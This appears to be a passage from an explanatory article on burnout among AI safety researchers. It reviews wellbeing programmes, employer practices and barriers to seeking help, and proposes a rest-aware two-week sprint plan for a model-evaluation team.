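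People often sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better three months later anyway, so a programme can look successful if there is no control group. *Effect of a participatory organizational-level occupational health intervention on job satisfaction* reports a trial of a different workplace programme, in which exhaustion fell by 0.16 points among staff who received the programme and by 0.29 points in the control group.

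According to Rethink Wellbeing's *12 weeks to feel better and do more good*, the CBT Lab takes four to six hours a week for eight weeks, a total of 32 to 48 hours. A participant who gained eight hours a week would make up that time within six weeks, but one who gained a single hour a week would need most of a year. Rethink Wellbeing could estimate the typical gain by randomly assigning half of its applicants to wait for the next round, then comparing the two groups before that round starts.

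### What employers in the field offer

Rethink Wellbeing says that some EA organisations give each employee a wellbeing budget, but that many smaller ones can't afford to. Participants in Rethink Wellbeing's groups in 2024 included staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In 2026 Rethink Wellbeing was offering free places and considering partnerships with employers, who could then provide the groups as a staff benefit.

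An employer's rules on work trials and dismissals may matter as much as a therapy budget. Lightcone told applicants in advance how long their trials would last, and Redwood reportedly planned to replace abrupt dismissals with two months' notice or feedback. A researcher who is burning out may not ask for help if they think they could lose their job for it. The STAR results after the merger announcement suggest that support does less for people who feel insecure in their jobs.

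AI companies have occasionally stopped work for a break. Wired reported in mid-2025 that OpenAI would largely shut down for a week in July so that its staff, many of whom had been working 80 hours a week, could recover. When everyone is away at once, messages from colleagues don't pile up. But a week off does little to reduce the workload during the rest of the year. Someone who worked 80 hours a week and had one week off every three months would still average about 74. A year later, OpenAI still had the long development pushes that employees described to the BBC.

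### Why available help goes unused

A coach with ten years in the effective altruism movement wrote on the EA Forum in 2026 that the field had enough coaches and therapists, but people weren't contacting them. One directory listed 80 providers. Outside conferences, the coach had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from people in the movement in nearly five years, and fewer than half of them became clients. The coach had not tried very hard to attract business, so other practices may be busier.

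Some people don't know what is available. Rethink Wellbeing advertises mainly on forums and in group chats, and struggles to reach organisations where it has no contacts. Others may think they are not ill enough, since most people in Spencer Greenberg's survey were under strain but had no clinical disorder.

Ordinary therapy can also be a poor fit. In a common CBT exercise, anxious people weigh the evidence for and against their fear. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this is unhelpful for someone who has already studied the evidence on AI and concluded that the danger is real. A therapist who keeps returning to the exercise may seem not to believe the client. The coach was responding to a forum post by someone who had looked for a therapist and found the existing lists not very useful.

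Some people probably also stay away from support groups because they worry about their status. Luisa Rodriguez said in the same interview that part of her wanted her manager to think she worked hard. Someone with that motive may not want to leave early every Tuesday to attend a group. BCG's consultants had similar worries, which faded once everyone on the team had to take a night off.

Employers could therefore offer help during working hours and to whole teams, so that nobody has to single themselves out. Regular meetings may also keep people involved. Kuhlmeier and colleagues report that participants attended 81% of sessions in the standard CBT Lab in 2024, compared with 51% in a version with less guidance, though people had chosen their own version. An engineer from another safety-critical industry said that staff from competing companies met regularly to work on shared safety problems,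 which made the engineer feel less alone with those problems. Some researchers who would never join a support group might go to a meeting like that.

### A two-week sprint for an evaluation team

The plan below is for a hypothetical team of five with two weeks to test a model before a company decides whether to release it. Nobody has tried the plan as a whole, and some of its numbers are judgement calls, but each part draws on evidence from other work.

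| Days | What the team does | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Saturday | Runs every test once, starting with the most important | 54 |
| Sunday | Rests | 0 |
| Monday to Thursday | Repeats doubtful tests, reads records and checks results | 36 |
| Friday | Finishes the report and starts no new tests | 9 |
| Saturday to Tuesday | Rests | 0 |

Six nine-hour days make 54 clocked hours. If breaks take 15 to 25% of that, as they did for Niel Bowerman, each person does about 40 to 46 focused hours. That is below the 49 hours at which munitions workers began to produce less per extra hour. The munitions data also support keeping Sunday free.

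Nobody sends work messages between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m., except to one person on call, so everyone else can spend eight hours in bed. In the two-week sleep experiment, only volunteers on that schedule stayed roughly stable. Automated tests run overnight, and most failed runs wait until morning. If the person on call has to get up, they start late the next day and approve no results. People can refuse night duty without giving a reason, since it is not safe for everyone. Each person also has one evening a week, fixed in advance, when nobody may contact them at all.

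A second person checks every result that could change the release decision, preferably in the morning and without knowing what the first person concluded. This helps catch rare signals that tired readers miss. If two readers each miss 20% of the worrying records independently, both will miss only 4%. Exhausted readers are more likely to miss the same records, so a second check can't replace sleep. The lead can also slip a few known examples of deception into the records to see whether the readers find them.

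The team can base its handovers on BCG's day-off experiment, in which consultants kept a log so that they could cover for each other. Each task has a main owner and a deputy, and every evening people write down what they finished, what they ruled out and which systems they changed. Standardised handovers also seemed to reduce errors in hospitals.

The recovery days go into the calendar before the sprint begins, and the lead accepts no other deadline for that week. Three full nights of sleep did not completely restore people after a week of short sleep, so this plan gives them five before they return on Wednesday. Each person works 99 hours over the two weeks instead of 80, then takes Monday and Tuesday off, which gives back 16 of the 19 extra hours. The sprint adds only three hours overall, but more of the work gets done before the deadline.

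Before starting, the team also agrees on rules for stopping, because tired people judge their own condition badly and Redwood's researchers took months to abandon a failing project. Anyone who sleeps less than six hours two nights in a row takes the next day off. If second checks find two serious mistakes in one day, the team starts no new tests until a rested person has reviewed that day's results. On the first Saturday, everyone says whether they can keep going for another week, as BCG's consultants did. On Monday, the lead drops the least important tests if there isn't enough time left for them all.

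Work ends on Friday evening even if some tests are unfinished. Only someone outside the team can extend the sprint, and only by postponing the release decision, so that nobody makes up the time at night. If the company won't postpone the decision, the report tells the people making it which tests the team did not run.
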